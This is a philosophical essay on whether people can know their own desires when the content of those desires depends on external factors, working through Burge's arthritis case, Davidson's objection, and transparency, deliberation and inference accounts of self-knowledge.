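Burge thinks people can have attitudes whose contents they don't fully understand. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, quotes a passage where Burge calls this possibility the key to the arthritis example. In that example, Bert doesn't know where arthritis can occur, but he knows that it stiffens the joints and that there are several kinds. On Burge's view, Bert knows enough to have beliefs about arthritis, so he should also know enough to want something done about it.

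Bert can also report this want correctly. Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, points out that the outside factors that shape both a thought and the thinker's report of it can include the usage of a community the thinker defers to. If the doctors' usage makes Bert's want about arthritis, it also makes his statement of that want about arthritis. Ruth's report could fail to match her want because she might have two concepts of endive, but Bert doesn't have this problem because he has only one concept of arthritis.

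Bert can also know what he wants without knowing that it is impossible. For centuries, mathematicians wanted a way to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. No such construction exists, but they knew what they were looking for. Bert could have discovered his mistake much more easily, by looking up "arthritis" in a dictionary. That makes him badly informed about arthritis, but it doesn't show that he didn't know what he wanted.

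Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, argues that deference to people who understand the concept better can't explain how Bert is able to think about arthritis, because people also think with half-understood concepts when they don't defer to anyone. Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of series, but arguably no one at the time, including him, fully grasped what a limit was. Someone may learn a concept at school, forget part of it without noticing, and see no reason to ask an expert. We would still describe these people's thoughts using the concepts they only partly grasp. Greenberg accepts that a critic could call such descriptions convenient but not literally true. Davidson makes a similar criticism of Burge.

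### Davidson's objection

Davidson tells the arthritis story about himself. He used to think that "arthritis" covered inflammation of the joints only when calcium deposits caused it, and he didn't know that gout counted. When a doctor told him, wrongly, that he had gout, he believed that he had gout but not that he had arthritis. On Burge's view, he also falsely believed that gout isn't a form of arthritis. In a community that used the word as he did, he would have had a true belief about some other disease instead. He couldn't have told from anything inside him which belief he had, so it seems that he didn't know what he believed.

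Davidson thinks this problem would be widespread. If Burge is right, anyone who is wrong about a word's public meaning is also wrong about the beliefs, hopes and fears they use it to express, and Burge himself says that such partial understanding is common. First-person authority would then be "very seriously compromised", so Davidson rejects Burge's account. He still thinks that contents depend on the things in the outside world that cause people to use their words, but he doesn't think that Bert's community can settle what Bert has in mind.

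Davidson also explains why people would describe Bert as Burge does. When little depends on the details, he says, we take people at their word because it is less trouble. He imagines that he and Arthur, who knows the correct definition, both say that Carl has arthritis. Someone who told a doctor diagnosing Carl by telephone only that both men believe Carl has arthritis could mislead the doctor. The caller would need to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must be caused by calcium deposits. Davidson takes this to show that the simple report wasn't quite right. Similarly, a nurse who told a specialist that Bert wants the arthritis in his thigh treated would have to add that Bert thinks arthritis can occur there.

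Burge could reply that the simple report is accurate but misleading. Davidson answers that the content of one belief depends on a person's other beliefs, so there is no simple rule for ascribing beliefs one at a time. But the nurse's addition also attributes a belief about arthritis to Bert. If Bert had no thoughts about arthritis, it would be wrong to say that he thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh, yet that is exactly what the specialist needs to know. The telephone call therefore supports Burge at least as well as it supports Davidson.

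Davidson's worry about authority also depends on a doubtful step from misunderstanding a word to misreporting one's beliefs or wants. Someone who misunderstands a word may have false beliefs about the thing it refers to, but it doesn't follow that they report the wrong belief or want. Davidson accepts this about Twin Earth, where he says each twin gives the right answer when asked what she believes, because her words have the same meaning in the answer as in the belief. Bert can correctly report what he believes and wants for the same reason.

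Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, thinks Davidson could have accepted Burge's description of Bert without giving up his principles. Davidson holds that other people's usage affects what a speaker means only if the speaker intends them to interpret his words according to that usage. Bert intends this when he talks to his doctor. He is saying roughly that doctors have identified a disease called arthritis, and that he thinks he has it in his thigh. But if he complains to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh.

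The same could be true of what he wants. If Bert tells his brother, "I want something for my arthritis", a cream that eased both pains might be what he wants. An hour later he could use "arthritis" to ask his doctor for something different, even though he hasn't moved and his surroundings haven't changed. On Jackman's account, the doctors' usage helps to determine what Bert wants only because Bert relies on it.

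### Saying something other than what one means

In *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, McCullagh (2002) argues that Burge and Davidson both make self-knowledge too easy. On one of Davidson's accounts, speakers know what they are saying if they can state what would make it true. Anyone can do this by repeating their own words, as in "My statement 'Wagner died happy' is true if and only if Wagner died happy." Burge requires only that people be able to think a thought while ascribing it to themselves. Ordinary speakers never fail these tests, but we sometimes say that someone doesn't know what he is saying.

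McCullagh's example comes from Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. While discussing a planned robbery, Perry Smith warns his partner, Dick Hickock, "The ineffable happens, things do take a turn." Perry seems to think that "ineffable" means something like "unexpected". Hickock complains elsewhere that Perry is "always using hundred-dollar words he doesn't half know the meaning of".

On McCullagh's account, Perry said in ordinary English that the ineffable happens, but he was trying to express the belief that the unexpected happens. We normally presume that a sincere statement has the same content as the belief it is meant to express. This is usually right, because most people learn most of their words from competent speakers or dictionaries, but it is wrong in Perry's case. McCullagh doesn't think externalism makes such mismatches more common, since the arguments for externalism start from the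 contents that people ordinarily ascribe to one another.

McCullagh suggests that a similar account applies to desires. Suppose Perry had said, "I want nothing ineffable to happen." He would have wanted nothing unexpected to happen, but he would have reported a different want. He might still have known that he wanted the robbery to go to plan, but he wouldn't have known that he had said something else.

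McCullagh doesn't discuss Bert, but someone could use this account to argue that Bert has a desire he doesn't know how to report. His sentence would be about arthritis because he is speaking English to a doctor, while his desire would be about a broader condition that can also affect the thigh. This is a weaker failure than not knowing what he wants, since he could know what he wants and still choose the wrong word for it.

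Moya's example of Andrew, who thinks "physician" means "physicist", is a clearer case. Suppose Andrew says, "I want my daughter to become a physician, not a doctor." If we hold him to the ordinary meanings of his words, nothing could fulfil his want, because every physician is a doctor. But Moya thinks only a crude externalist would say Andrew is wrong to treat his thoughts about doctors and physicians as different. It would be just as crude to say that he wants something impossible. So if we don't take Andrew's word at face value, we need a reason to take Bert's that way.

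### What people say when someone corrects them

One reason is that Bert and Andrew would respond differently to correction. Andrew would probably say, "Then I meant a physicist," changing his word but not what he wants. Perry would presumably do the same. When the doctor tells Bert that arthritis affects only the joints, Bert might instead keep the word and give up a belief, saying, "Then I was wrong about what I have."

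On Jackman's account, Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, that his doctor is talking about arthritis, and perhaps that he heard a news report about arthritis that afternoon. Once he learns how the doctor uses the word, he can't keep all these beliefs and still use the word in a single sense. He gives up the belief about his thigh, which suggests that he was relying on the common usage all along. This reply fits Burge's account best. Bert's mistake was about his leg, so the reply also doesn't concede that he was wrong about what he wanted.

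Åsa Wikforss has argued that Bert's mistake might not be conceptual. Doctors could discover that arthritis affects ligaments too, so someone who doubts the current definition may understand the concept as well as doctors do. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates that Bert is wrong about where arthritis occurs. But if Wikforss is right about some real patients, their disagreement with their doctors is about medicine, which gives us even less reason to doubt that they know what they want.

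Davidson has to explain Bert's reply differently. According to Jackman, Davidson thinks Bert meant something else by "arthritis" before the correction and then changed his meaning to make communication easier. People sometimes do this, for example when they adopt a colleague's term to save time. But unlike Bert, they don't usually say that their earlier belief was false.

Bert might instead say, "Then treat whatever is in my thigh." The doctor then knows what to do next, but the reply doesn't settle which account is right. On Burge's view, Bert already wanted his thigh treated, and he wanted the arthritis in it treated because he thought arthritis was the problem. When he learns that it isn't, he falls back on the more general want. Davidson could say that Bert had been trying to express the general want from the start. On the account that borrows from McCullagh, Bert's earlier sentence misreported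 his want, and his new one reports it correctly.

Part of this want may not depend on how Bert classifies his ailment. In *Other Bodies*, Burge discusses *de re* attitudes, which are attitudes towards a particular thing. In his example, Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with a rotten apple that looked the same, Alfred's belief would have had the same content but applied to a different apple. Similarly, Bert can want the ailment in his thigh treated without knowing what it is. If it turns out to be a strained muscle, treating the muscle fulfils this want.

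The doctor shouldn't assume every patient would give this reply. Suppose Bert's father had arthritis that eventually crippled his hands, and Bert wanted his thigh treated only because he was afraid the same would happen to him. On learning that the pain isn't arthritis, he might tell the doctor to leave the thigh alone.

Someone who rejects the correction altogether may still have the same concept as everyone else. Sawyer describes another of Burge's examples, in which a man who can recognise sofas comes to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, and that nobody is supposed to sit on them. If a salesman quoted the dictionary to him, he would say that the dictionary was wrong about sofas. He would still be talking about sofas, and if he wanted one, an ordinary sofa would do. Someone else might insist on calling stools "chairs" even after others have pointed out that this isn't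 what the word means. Jackman thinks that such a speaker does mean something different by "chair", so a stool may be what he wants when he asks for a "chair".

### Whether rejecting Burge's account protects authority

Davidson rejected Burge's account largely to protect people's authority about their own minds. But Jackman argues that internalists have to accept more unnoticed changes of concept than externalists do, and this argument also counts against Davidson's reading of Bert. On that reading, before the appointment Bert wanted some broader condition treated, so he is wrong when he says afterwards that he had wanted his arthritis treated. Boghossian asked whether the reason the traveller between planets can't say what he used to think is that he never knew, and Jackman points out that we can ask the same question about Bert.

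The problem may also affect people whom nobody has corrected. Counterfeit coins can undermine someone's knowledge that a coin is real just by being common in their surroundings. If an alternative concept can undermine someone's knowledge in the same way, the experts' concepts could do this to anyone willing to defer to those experts.

Bert's mistake is also harder to explain than Ruth's. Ruth doesn't know that the people around her use "endive" for a different leaf, so she wrongly thinks her wants haven't changed. After talking to the doctor, Bert knows how others use "arthritis" and that he doesn't have it in his thigh. If he is still wrong about what he wanted, the reason isn't ignorance of his surroundings.

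Davidson could answer that first-person authority covers only present attitudes, so a mistake about an earlier want doesn't threaten it. He could also say that Bert knew what he wanted at the time but couldn't compare it with what he wanted later. Both replies are reasonable, but externalists can make them too. If the replies protect authority on Davidson's account, they also protect it on Burge's, and Davidson loses his main reason for preferring his own account.

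### What an expert can supply

Bert can't correctly explain what arthritis is, but he grasps the concept well enough to want things done about it. Sawyer distinguishes grasping a concept from being able to give a correct account of it. The man with strange views about sofas can pick one out in a shop, but he gives a wrong explanation of what sofas are.

Knowing what would fulfil a want is different again. In *Other Bodies*, Burge imagines people who use the word "elm" without a clear idea of what elms look like. Suppose one of them wants an elm for her garden. She may be able to repeat a dictionary definition but unable to pick out an elm at a nursery. The man who wants a sofa has the opposite difficulty, since he knows which object he wants but can't correctly say what it is.

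An expert can often help with both problems. A doctor can explain arthritis to Bert, and a nursery worker can point to the elm. Such help isn't always available, since nobody in Newton's time could have fully explained limits to him. But people don't need either kind of help to have authority about what they want. When a customer says she wants an elm, nobody assumes she can recognise one. If she points to a beech, the person serving her can correct her belief about the tree without doubting that she wants an elm.

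A person has authority about wanting something only if she has the concept of it, and an expert can't supply that concept retroactively. Someone who has never heard of elms can learn about them and then start to want one, but the lesson can't show that she wanted an elm before.

It can be unclear whether someone has enough of a concept to form a want with it. McCullagh discusses an example from Gareth Evans, in which a man in a pub overhears a conversation about someone called Louis and asks what Louis did next. He knows almost nothing about Louis, but he can want to know the rest of the story, and the others can tell him. A week later, he repeats what he heard to someone who wasn't there. Evans doubted that he was still saying anything about Louis, because little now connected him to Louis. McCullagh thinks some connection remains, since the man could still recognise the people from the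 pub and get more news from them. If so, he can presumably still want to know what happened to Louis.

When someone's words don't match what they want, as with Perry and Andrew, an expert can explain what the words mean, but the explanation doesn't settle what the speaker had in mind. Someone has to tell Andrew that a physician is a doctor, and then Andrew has to say whether he was hoping for a physicist. Similarly, Bert's doctor can use her medical knowledge to work out what is wrong with his thigh, but not whether he wants it treated.

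## Knowing that the attitude is a desire

Bert's doctor would normally just ask him whether he wants his thigh treated, and Bert would know the answer. It is hard to explain how he knows. Burge's self-verifying judgments don't explain it, because Bert could judge that he wants his thigh treated when he doesn't.

Boghossian makes this point in *Content and Self-Knowledge*. It applies both to standing desires, which a person can have while thinking about something else, and to wants that come on suddenly. A person can bring about a thought just by judging that they are having it, but they can't bring about a craving for a cigarette that way. So it doesn't help Burge that sudden wants come and go as thoughts do.

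So Ruth could be wrong in two ways when she says "I want endive". She could want the other leaf, or she could want neither and just feel that she ought to eat more greens. Burge's mechanism helps at most with the first mistake. His later argument about entitlement covers both, but it doesn't explain how people usually get these judgments right.

### Mistaking one attitude for another

In 1996 Bernecker argued that Burge's account explains how someone can know what they believe, but not how they can know that they believe it rather than, for example, doubt it. He also argued that if externalism is true, people can make a kind of mistake about their attitudes that they can't make about the contents of their current thoughts. Their knowledge of the attitudes would then be less privileged than their knowledge of the contents.

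Gibbons had at first explained only how people know the contents of their mental states. He took up the attitudes in a 2001 paper, because his earlier explanation doesn't simply extend to them. A belief about a desire may take its content from the desire, but it can't take its attitude from the desire, because it is a belief. Ruth has to classify her state as a want, and she could misclassify it. An externalist could say that desires reliably cause people to believe that they have them, and that this is enough for knowledge. But an internalist could say that too, and both would have to allow that the process sometimes fails.

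It is less clear why externalism would make such mistakes more likely. Moving to Britain may change what Ruth means by "endive", but it doesn't turn a want into a fear. In *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, Drayson distinguishes Putnam and Burge's externalism about contents from Timothy Williamson's later externalism about attitudes. Knowing is the clearest example of an attitude that depends on the world, since nobody can know that a shop is open unless it is. For this reason, Byrne thinks it is easier to know a fact than to know that one knows it. Wanting doesn't depend on the world in this way, because someone can want the shop to be open when it is shut.

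Externalism could still cause trouble through the word "want", which people learn from each other like other words. Byrne imagines going to an Indian restaurant with a dull companion because the companion would otherwise refuse to publish his poetry. He dislikes the food and expects a miserable evening, so in the ordinary sense he doesn't want to go. But many philosophers, following Thomas Nagel, hold that anyone who does something intentionally must want to do it. Suppose a student grows up with the ordinary use and then spends years among philosophers who use the word more broadly. If her word changes meaning as Ruth's did, she could say "I'm going, but I don't want to" truly in her first year and falsely in her tenth, without noticing any difference.

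This would be a slow switch in the concept of an attitude. It wouldn't do much harm, since the two uses coincide for most of what people want. She could also describe her motive correctly in other words, by saying she was dreading the dinner and going for the sake of her poems.

### Getting the attitude roughly right

Bernecker later argued that people can know their own attitudes without identifying them exactly. In his view, their report has to match the attitude's direction of fit and its polarity. Direction of fit is whether the attitude is supposed to match the world, as a belief is, or the world is supposed to match the attitude, as with a desire. Polarity is positive if the person favours the thing and negative if they are against it. Someone who hoped for a thing can therefore know this even if she reports having preferred it, but someone who doubted a claim can't know this by reporting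 that she believed it.

Bernecker adds that if the person isn't relying on inference, her report may describe the attitude as weaker than it is, but not as stronger. She may describe deep love as affection, or hatred as dislike, but not the other way round. He develops this standard for past attitudes and says it applies to present ones too.

The standard is generous, perhaps too generous for desires. Suppose Ruth badly wants to move to the coast, but reports only that she would quite like to. She has got the direction and polarity right but understated the strength, which the standard allows. Nothing she says is false, so it is reasonable to count her report as knowledge. But a friend who took her at her word might not bother to tell her about a cottage for sale there.

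A slow switch doesn't affect whether a report meets this part of the standard, because an attitude's direction and polarity don't depend on what it is about. Both are the same for Ruth's want for the pale leaf in Britain as in Ohio. But a standard for accurate reports doesn't explain how people find out what they want, and philosophers disagree about how they do, even for people who have never been switched.

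### Asking whether the thing is desirable

In 1982 Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks us whether we think there will be a third world war, we think about the prospects for war and not about our own minds. Byrne turns this into a rule for finding out what one believes: if something is so, believe that you believe it. Anyone who tries to follow this rule ends up with a true belief about themselves. If Jim takes it to be raining, and so concludes that he believes it is raining, then he does believe it. Jim can't use the rule to find out what Pam believes, which explains why his access to his own beliefs is peculiar to him.

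Byrne thinks people know their desires in a similar way, by following this rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. By "desirable" he means pleasant, excellent or otherwise attractive overall. Suppose a companion asks whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, decides that the Indian restaurant is best, and replies that he wants to go there. A rule of believing that you want to do whatever is best would fit this reply, but it would miss other desires, because he might also want sushi. It would also give the wrong answer about the dinner with the dull companion, which is the best of a bad set of options.

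The rule would be circular if people had to know they wanted something before they could tell it was desirable. Byrne argues that they don't. When he considers joining a discussion in his department's lounge, he asks whether the others would admire his remarks or whether he would embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in.

The rule fails for someone lying miserably on the sofa who knows that a bike ride by the river would be delightful and still has no desire to go. Byrne replies that such a person wouldn't follow the rule. He knows that he intends to stay on the sofa and that there is nothing good about staying there. He concludes that if he wanted to cycle, he would be getting on his bike. Other evidence can override the rule in this way, and Byrne claims only that the rule usually gives the right answer. But the overriding evidence here is the person's knowledge of what he intends,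 so he has to know something about his own mind already, and looking outward isn't enough.

If Ruth uses the rule in Britain, she asks whether it would be good to have some endive, decides that it would, and concludes that she wants endive. Her question and her answer use the same concept, so the rule itself doesn't create a mismatch. But she may be asking about the wrong leaf. Suppose a memory of her grandmother's salad made her want the pale leaf this morning, and she now considers the endive on a British menu. The rule will lead her to believe that she wants the curly leaf. She may well want that too, since people tend to want what they find desirable, but it isn't the desire she had this morning.

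### Why looking outward may not be enough

Lauren Ashwell argues in *Knowing Our Desires* that judgments of value and desires fail to match too often for one to reveal the other. Burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, so it would be desirable in one respect, but she knows that she has no desire to do it. Byrne could answer that burning them isn't desirable overall. Her other cases are harder to answer. A dentist can convince someone that flossing is desirable without making them want to floss. Someone may remember why a favourite hobby was worthwhile and no longer feel drawn to it. Conversely, a person can know that she wants another drink while judging that it would be a bad idea.

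Ashwell considers replacing judgments of value with appearances. The second glass of wine looks attractive even to someone who thinks she shouldn't have it, and flossing doesn't look attractive even to someone who trusts her dentist. Appearances fit these cases better than judgments do, but she raises two objections. The first is that people can like something without feeling any motivation to get it, or feel motivated to get something they don't like. She cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggesting that different brain systems produce liking and motivation. An attractive appearance seems to go with liking. To find out whether she is motivated, a person has to notice an inner push or pull.

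Her second objection comes from Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman's research on children. By about two and a half, children understand that different people want different things. They usually can't contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after age three. If children learned what they wanted by seeing objects as simply desirable, we would expect them to assume that everyone wanted the same things.

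This evidence counts against only one version of the outward-looking view. A child who thinks of olives as nice for Dad and nasty for her can apply a rule like Byrne's to herself without applying it to everyone. But then she is no longer looking only at the olives. Marcus makes this objection to Byrne in *Knowing what you Want*, arguing that if "tastes good" means "tastes good to me", then someone who infers that they want apple juice from the fact that it tastes good has started from a fact about themselves. Ashwell concludes that people have to attend to the object but also "keep one eye on ourselves".

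### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues instead that people look outward because they are deciding what to want, and that their authority comes from this. Someone who asks herself whether she wants to change jobs considers whether changing jobs is worth wanting. If she concludes that it is, she forms the desire and can say that she has it. If she could learn of the desire only from a therapist, she would know about it as she might know about someone else's, and Moran would say that she was alienated from it. He doesn't apply this account to bodily urges such as hunger, which simply come over people.

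Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, objects that this fails on both readings of "worth wanting". If it means that the thing would be good, then deliberation isn't a reliable guide to what someone wants, because desires often don't follow judgments of goodness. Someone can judge it better to cycle to work and still want to drive, or think that rewatching old films is a waste of the day and still want to watch them. Moran himself accepts that a person can be attracted to an activity because it is disgusting and still acknowledge the desire as their own.

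Suppose instead that it means the thing is attractive to the person. To work out whether a new job is attractive, she has to compare its salary, hours and location with what she wants from a job. So she must already know some of her desires, and she can't have first learned them by deliberating. If she learned them by observing her own behaviour, anyone else could have learned them the same way, and she might easily have misread the evidence. Webber illustrates this with Daniel, a character in a novel by Jean-Paul Sartre, who decides to drown his cats to prove that he isn't sentimental. At the river he finds he can't do it. He had considered how he treated the cats, but had not seen how much he wanted to go on caring for them.

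Webber takes his own account from Sartre. Desires affect how things appear, so a glass of water looks inviting to someone thirsty and a cat looks appealing to Daniel. People can therefore learn what they want by attending to how things strike them. This is close to the proposal that Ashwell rejects, and her distinction between liking and wanting is a problem for it too. One of Webber's examples partly answers the problem. To someone who wants to get to work on time, the alarm clock seems to demand that they get up, which is quite different from getting up seeming pleasant.

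Neither method would help Ruth find out which leaf she had wanted before she moved. If she deliberates in a British shop, she may form a new want for the leaf in front of her and know that she has it. In *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, Gertler (2011) raises the similar worry that considering whether something is true can create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. The more Ruth's deliberation shapes what she wants now, the less she can learn from it about what she wanted before. Attending to how endive strikes her doesn't create a new want this way, but she knows endive only as something chopped up in salads, where both leaves strike her alike.

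### Inferring a want from what goes through one's mind

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) argues that Moran conflates knowing what one wants with knowing what to want. Someone can set aside whether a thing is sensible, or good for her family, and still ask whether she wants it. Lawlor thinks people often have to find out what they want, and that they do so by inference.

Lawlor's example is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She doesn't know whether this is a wish, a question or a passing thought. Over the next weeks she catches herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tells herself, "I think I want another," and waits to see whether the thought lasts. In Lawlor's view, Katherine is looking for the cause of these images and feelings,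 which a desire for a second child would explain.

Two signs suggest that she has found the right answer. The desire explains why her mind keeps returning to babies, and once she acknowledges it, she stops asking herself whether she wants a child and starts wondering how they could manage it. Neither sign is conclusive. Lawlor points out that some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they think of and arrange their lives to fit it. Others try out a desire for a while, for example by keeping the old baby clothes, and this can look very much like having it.

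Katherine could also be right that she wants something and wrong about what it is. In one version of the story, she notices that the child in her daydreams is always like her son. She realises that she wants to have him all over again rather than have a second child. If she had stopped reflecting sooner, she would have been mistaken about the content of her desire, even though she had never moved and her words had never changed meaning.

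The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker would say that inference is unnecessary, because a rational person who understands what wanting is will know her own desires. If she would say yes to "Shall I give you this?", she will also say yes to "Do you want it?" Lawlor replies that the first question can be as hard to answer as the second. If someone could offer Katherine another child, she wouldn't know what to say until she had attended to the feelings the offer provoked. Lawlor agrees that some wants, such as wanting a cool drink, are so simple that people seem to just know them.

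One advantage of inference after a slow switch is that it can use a person's history. Suppose a friend explains to Ruth how the British use "endive". Ruth could then reason that because her craving always comes with memories of her grandmother's kitchen, it is probably for the leaf they ate in Ohio. Goldberg's guidelines for interpreting travellers would give the same result. But she wouldn't know this from the armchair, because she would need her friend's information. Without it, she could infer only that she wants what she calls "endive".

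### Looking forward to it

Marcus agrees that people can learn what they want by inference, but thinks they usually know it in another way. He compares three cases in which Issa goes to the freezer for ice cream. In the first, she is following the advice of her roommate, who has told her that ice cream is the only thing that ever satisfies her in this mood. In the second, she feels listless and expects, from past experience, that ice cream will cheer her up. In the third, she wakes in the night craving it. She may know in all three cases that ice cream will please her, but she acts on a desire for ice cream in the ordinary way only in the third.

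She enjoys imagining the ice cream only in the third case. Marcus, following Aristotle, holds that her desire consists in this enjoyment, which is a faint version of the pleasure she expects from eating. Because the enjoyment is already directed at ice cream, she doesn't have to infer what she wants. Marcus thinks this improves on Jordi Fernández's account, which starts from sensations such as thirst. Nobody's sensations are detailed enough for them to know from those sensations that they want apple juice and not pear juice.

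Marcus limits his account to desires for things people expect to enjoy. A father who divides the bacon equally between his children because it is fair may not look forward to doing it. He knows he wants to divide it equally because he knows he has judged it to be right.

People often enjoy imagining something and then don't enjoy the thing itself. In one of Marcus's examples, someone longs for an affair with a film star, has one, and is miserable. We could say that they wanted the affair and it was a mistake, or that they only thought they wanted it. Marcus considers the second description more fundamental. On his account, people know what they want when the thing they pursue gives them the pleasure they anticipated, so they can't be certain until they have it. He regards this as ordinary ignorance, which doesn't need to be explained by repression or self-deception.

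The view that a disappointed person never had the desire seems too demanding. Someone who orders liver out of curiosity and hates it has still got what she wanted. Marcus allows a secondary sense of "want", in which people want what the anticipation of pleasure leads them to pursue. We need that sense to say what would fulfil a desire.

His more fundamental sense has an odd consequence for Ruth. If she can't tell the two leaves apart by taste, either could give her the pleasure she imagined. If that pleasure settles what she wants, either leaf will do, and the switch makes no difference. This is plausible when she just fancies something bitter. But if she wants the leaf her grandmother used, enjoying the other one doesn't show that she has got it. She can learn from the pleasure of imagining the salad that she wants something, but she can't confirm what she wanted by enjoying the salad.

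### An answer that helps to make itself true

The other accounts mostly assume that there is a fact about what someone wants before they ask themselves. Derek Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* (2017) that there isn't always such a fact about what someone wants most. His reason, given in an earlier version of the paper, is that the strength of a desire seems to depend both on how strongly it moves the person to act and on how intensely they feel it, so it can be unclear which of two desires is stronger. Suppose Ruth feels an intense longing to go to a concert, but a less intense wish to stay at home has more influence on what she does. When she asks herself what she wants to do and answers "go to the concert", her answer may help make it true that this is what she wants most.

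Charles Taylor had a similar but more ambitious view. According to Lawlor, he thinks that people's emotions and related desires depend partly on how people interpret them. But he denies that renaming a feeling is enough to change it. Baker's claim is easier to accept because he says only that the judgment sometimes plays this role, and only partly determines the result.

The judgment can also fail to settle anything. The man on the sofa could announce that he most wants to go cycling, but if he feels no longing to go and makes no move towards the bike, saying so doesn't make it true. Katherine's case is more difficult. If she settles on an answer to escape her uncertainty, Lawlor would say she may have got it wrong. But if her desires were evenly balanced beforehand, her answer could tip them. What happens next is some evidence either way. If the old daydreams and envy come back, her answer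 probably didn't settle the matter.

This kind of judgment is closer than the others to Burge's self-verifying judgments, since making it helps to make it true. But it ranks desires that a person already has. If Ruth decides that she wants endive more than bread, her decision may help to make her desire for endive the stronger one, though it doesn't determine which leaf that desire was for.

### How much of the doubt comes from externalism

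Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, describes a doubt about people's knowledge of their desires that would remain even if externalism were false. Many philosophers think that all desires are dispositions, for example to act in ways that would bring about what the person wants. People seem to have privileged access to some of their desires, as when a man whose car has broken down in the desert knows that he wants water. But it is hard to see how anyone could have privileged access to a disposition. To know that they had one, they would have to know how they would act in certain circumstances, which other people could often work out from the same evidence. These three claims can't all be true.

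Peterson compares this problem with Boghossian's puzzle and points out that the problem doesn't depend on externalism, since it would arise even if a desire's content were entirely internal to the person. His solution is to deny that all desires are dispositions. He thinks wanting something involves a distinctive feeling of attraction, and that people know their desires through this feeling.

Dennis Stampe's tennis example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some independent support for separating desires from dispositions. A nervous player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the belief disposes her to serve that way, even though she doesn't want to double fault. So even if she could predict what she was about to do, she would need another way of knowing what she wanted.

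The other failures don't depend on externalism either. An internalist still has to explain how the man on the sofa can see that cycling is desirable without wanting to go, and why Daniel didn't foresee what would happen at the river. Katherine would find it just as hard to tell whether she wants another child if internalism were true. So unless the word "want" itself changes its meaning, doubts about whether someone wants something come from ordinary psychology. Bernecker was right that Burge's mechanism doesn't cover the attitude, but people would need some other way of knowing their attitudes even if all content were narrow.

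Doubts about exactly what someone wants can come from either source. Katherine's confusion between a second child and the same child again is ordinary, but Ruth's uncertainty between the two leaves depends on how the people around her use a word. Externalism adds doubts like Ruth's, which arise only when someone can't distinguish two things and her surroundings help determine which one she wants. Most people are uncertain about their desires far more often than they go through anything like a slow switch, so ordinary psychology probably accounts for most of the doubt.

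The remedies differ too. Katherine can learn more by paying attention to her daydreams, waiting a few months or looking after a friend's baby for a weekend. Ruth wouldn't find out which leaf she wants by daydreaming about salads. She would need to ask someone what "endive" means in Britain and in Ohio, though the answer wouldn't tell her whether she was in the mood for a salad.

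## What a stated preference is evidence of

People often have to act on what someone else says they want, and they can go wrong in several ways. Suppose Ruth tells a neighbour who is on his way to the greengrocer's, "I want endive." To bring back the right thing, he has to settle four questions:

1. What does "endive" mean when Ruth says it?
2. Does she want it, or did she just name something because he had offered to go?
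3. How much does she want it, if it costs twice as much as spinach?
4. Which of the things on the shelf would satisfy her?

Her statement is good evidence on the second question and weaker evidence on the third. It helps less with the first and fourth because he has to understand the statement before he can use it.

Externalism adds doubt mainly at the first step. The neighbour could know exactly how Ruth feels and still not know which leaf she means, since that depends on where she has lived and who she has talked to. The doubt carries over to the fourth step, because the content of a want determines what would satisfy it. But the fourth step can also go wrong for ordinary reasons, as when he knows that she wants the pale leaf but mistakenly brings back a small Chinese cabbage.

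The second and third steps are mostly matters of ordinary psychology, though confusion about content can make the evidence for the third misleading. If Ruth once said she would walk five miles for some endive, and she was thinking of the pale leaf in her grandmother's salad, she showed how much she wanted that leaf. Her neighbour would be wrong to count this as evidence of how much she wants the curly kind.

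### Why a hearer has to trust the speaker

In a 1984 essay, Davidson argued that a hearer has to start by presuming that the speaker knows what her own words mean. He wanted to explain first-person authority, and he thought the usual explanations only redescribed it. Philosophers often point out that people can say what they believe or want without relying on evidence, but this can't be why we trust them, because claims made without evidence aren't generally more reliable than claims made with it.

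Davidson's example is his own statement "Wagner died happy". His argument begins with two assumptions that favour neither side:

1. The speaker and the hearer both know that the speaker holds the sentence true.
2. They both know that the speaker knows what he meant by it.
3. It follows that the speaker knows which belief he has expressed. The hearer may not, because he may not know what the sentence meant.

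Davidson then has to explain why the hearer should grant the speaker this knowledge of meaning. He imagines two people with no common language learning to communicate. The hearer's only evidence is which sounds the speaker makes and what is happening at the time. The hearer has nothing to interpret unless the sounds form a pattern, and if they form one he can interpret, they generally mean what the speaker intends. He could never discover that the speaker was misusing the whole language, because nobody else uses it and there is no other standard for it to meet.

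Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*, calls this a transcendental explanation, meaning that the presumption is a condition of interpreting anyone. He rejects the reading McCullagh criticised, on which being able to repeat your own words is enough to know what you mean by them. Someone who knows no Spanish can truly say that by "Está lloviendo" she means *está lloviendo*, without knowing that the sentence is about rain.

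For wants, the argument supports only the first of the neighbour's four steps. Davidson developed it for beliefs, and to hold "Wagner died happy" true is to believe something. But if Ruth holds "I want endive" true and knows what it means, it follows only that she believes she wants endive. The man on the sofa could sincerely say he wanted to go cycling, know what he meant, and still have no desire to go. We could repair the argument by assuming that speaker and hearer both know the speaker wants the thing, but that would assume the answer to the second question.

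The presumption is also only general, since Davidson accepts that speakers can be wrong about what particular words of theirs mean. His imaginary speaker has only one listener, whereas Ruth shares her words with millions of people. According to Hossein Khani, William Child argued that sharing words with others limits a speaker's authority. If she intends to use a word as others do, she has no special authority about what it means when they use it, and so none about what it means when she does. Hossein Khani replies that Davidson doesn't tie meaning to common usage. In Davidson's example, Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" and means a nice arrangement of epithets, and people understand her.

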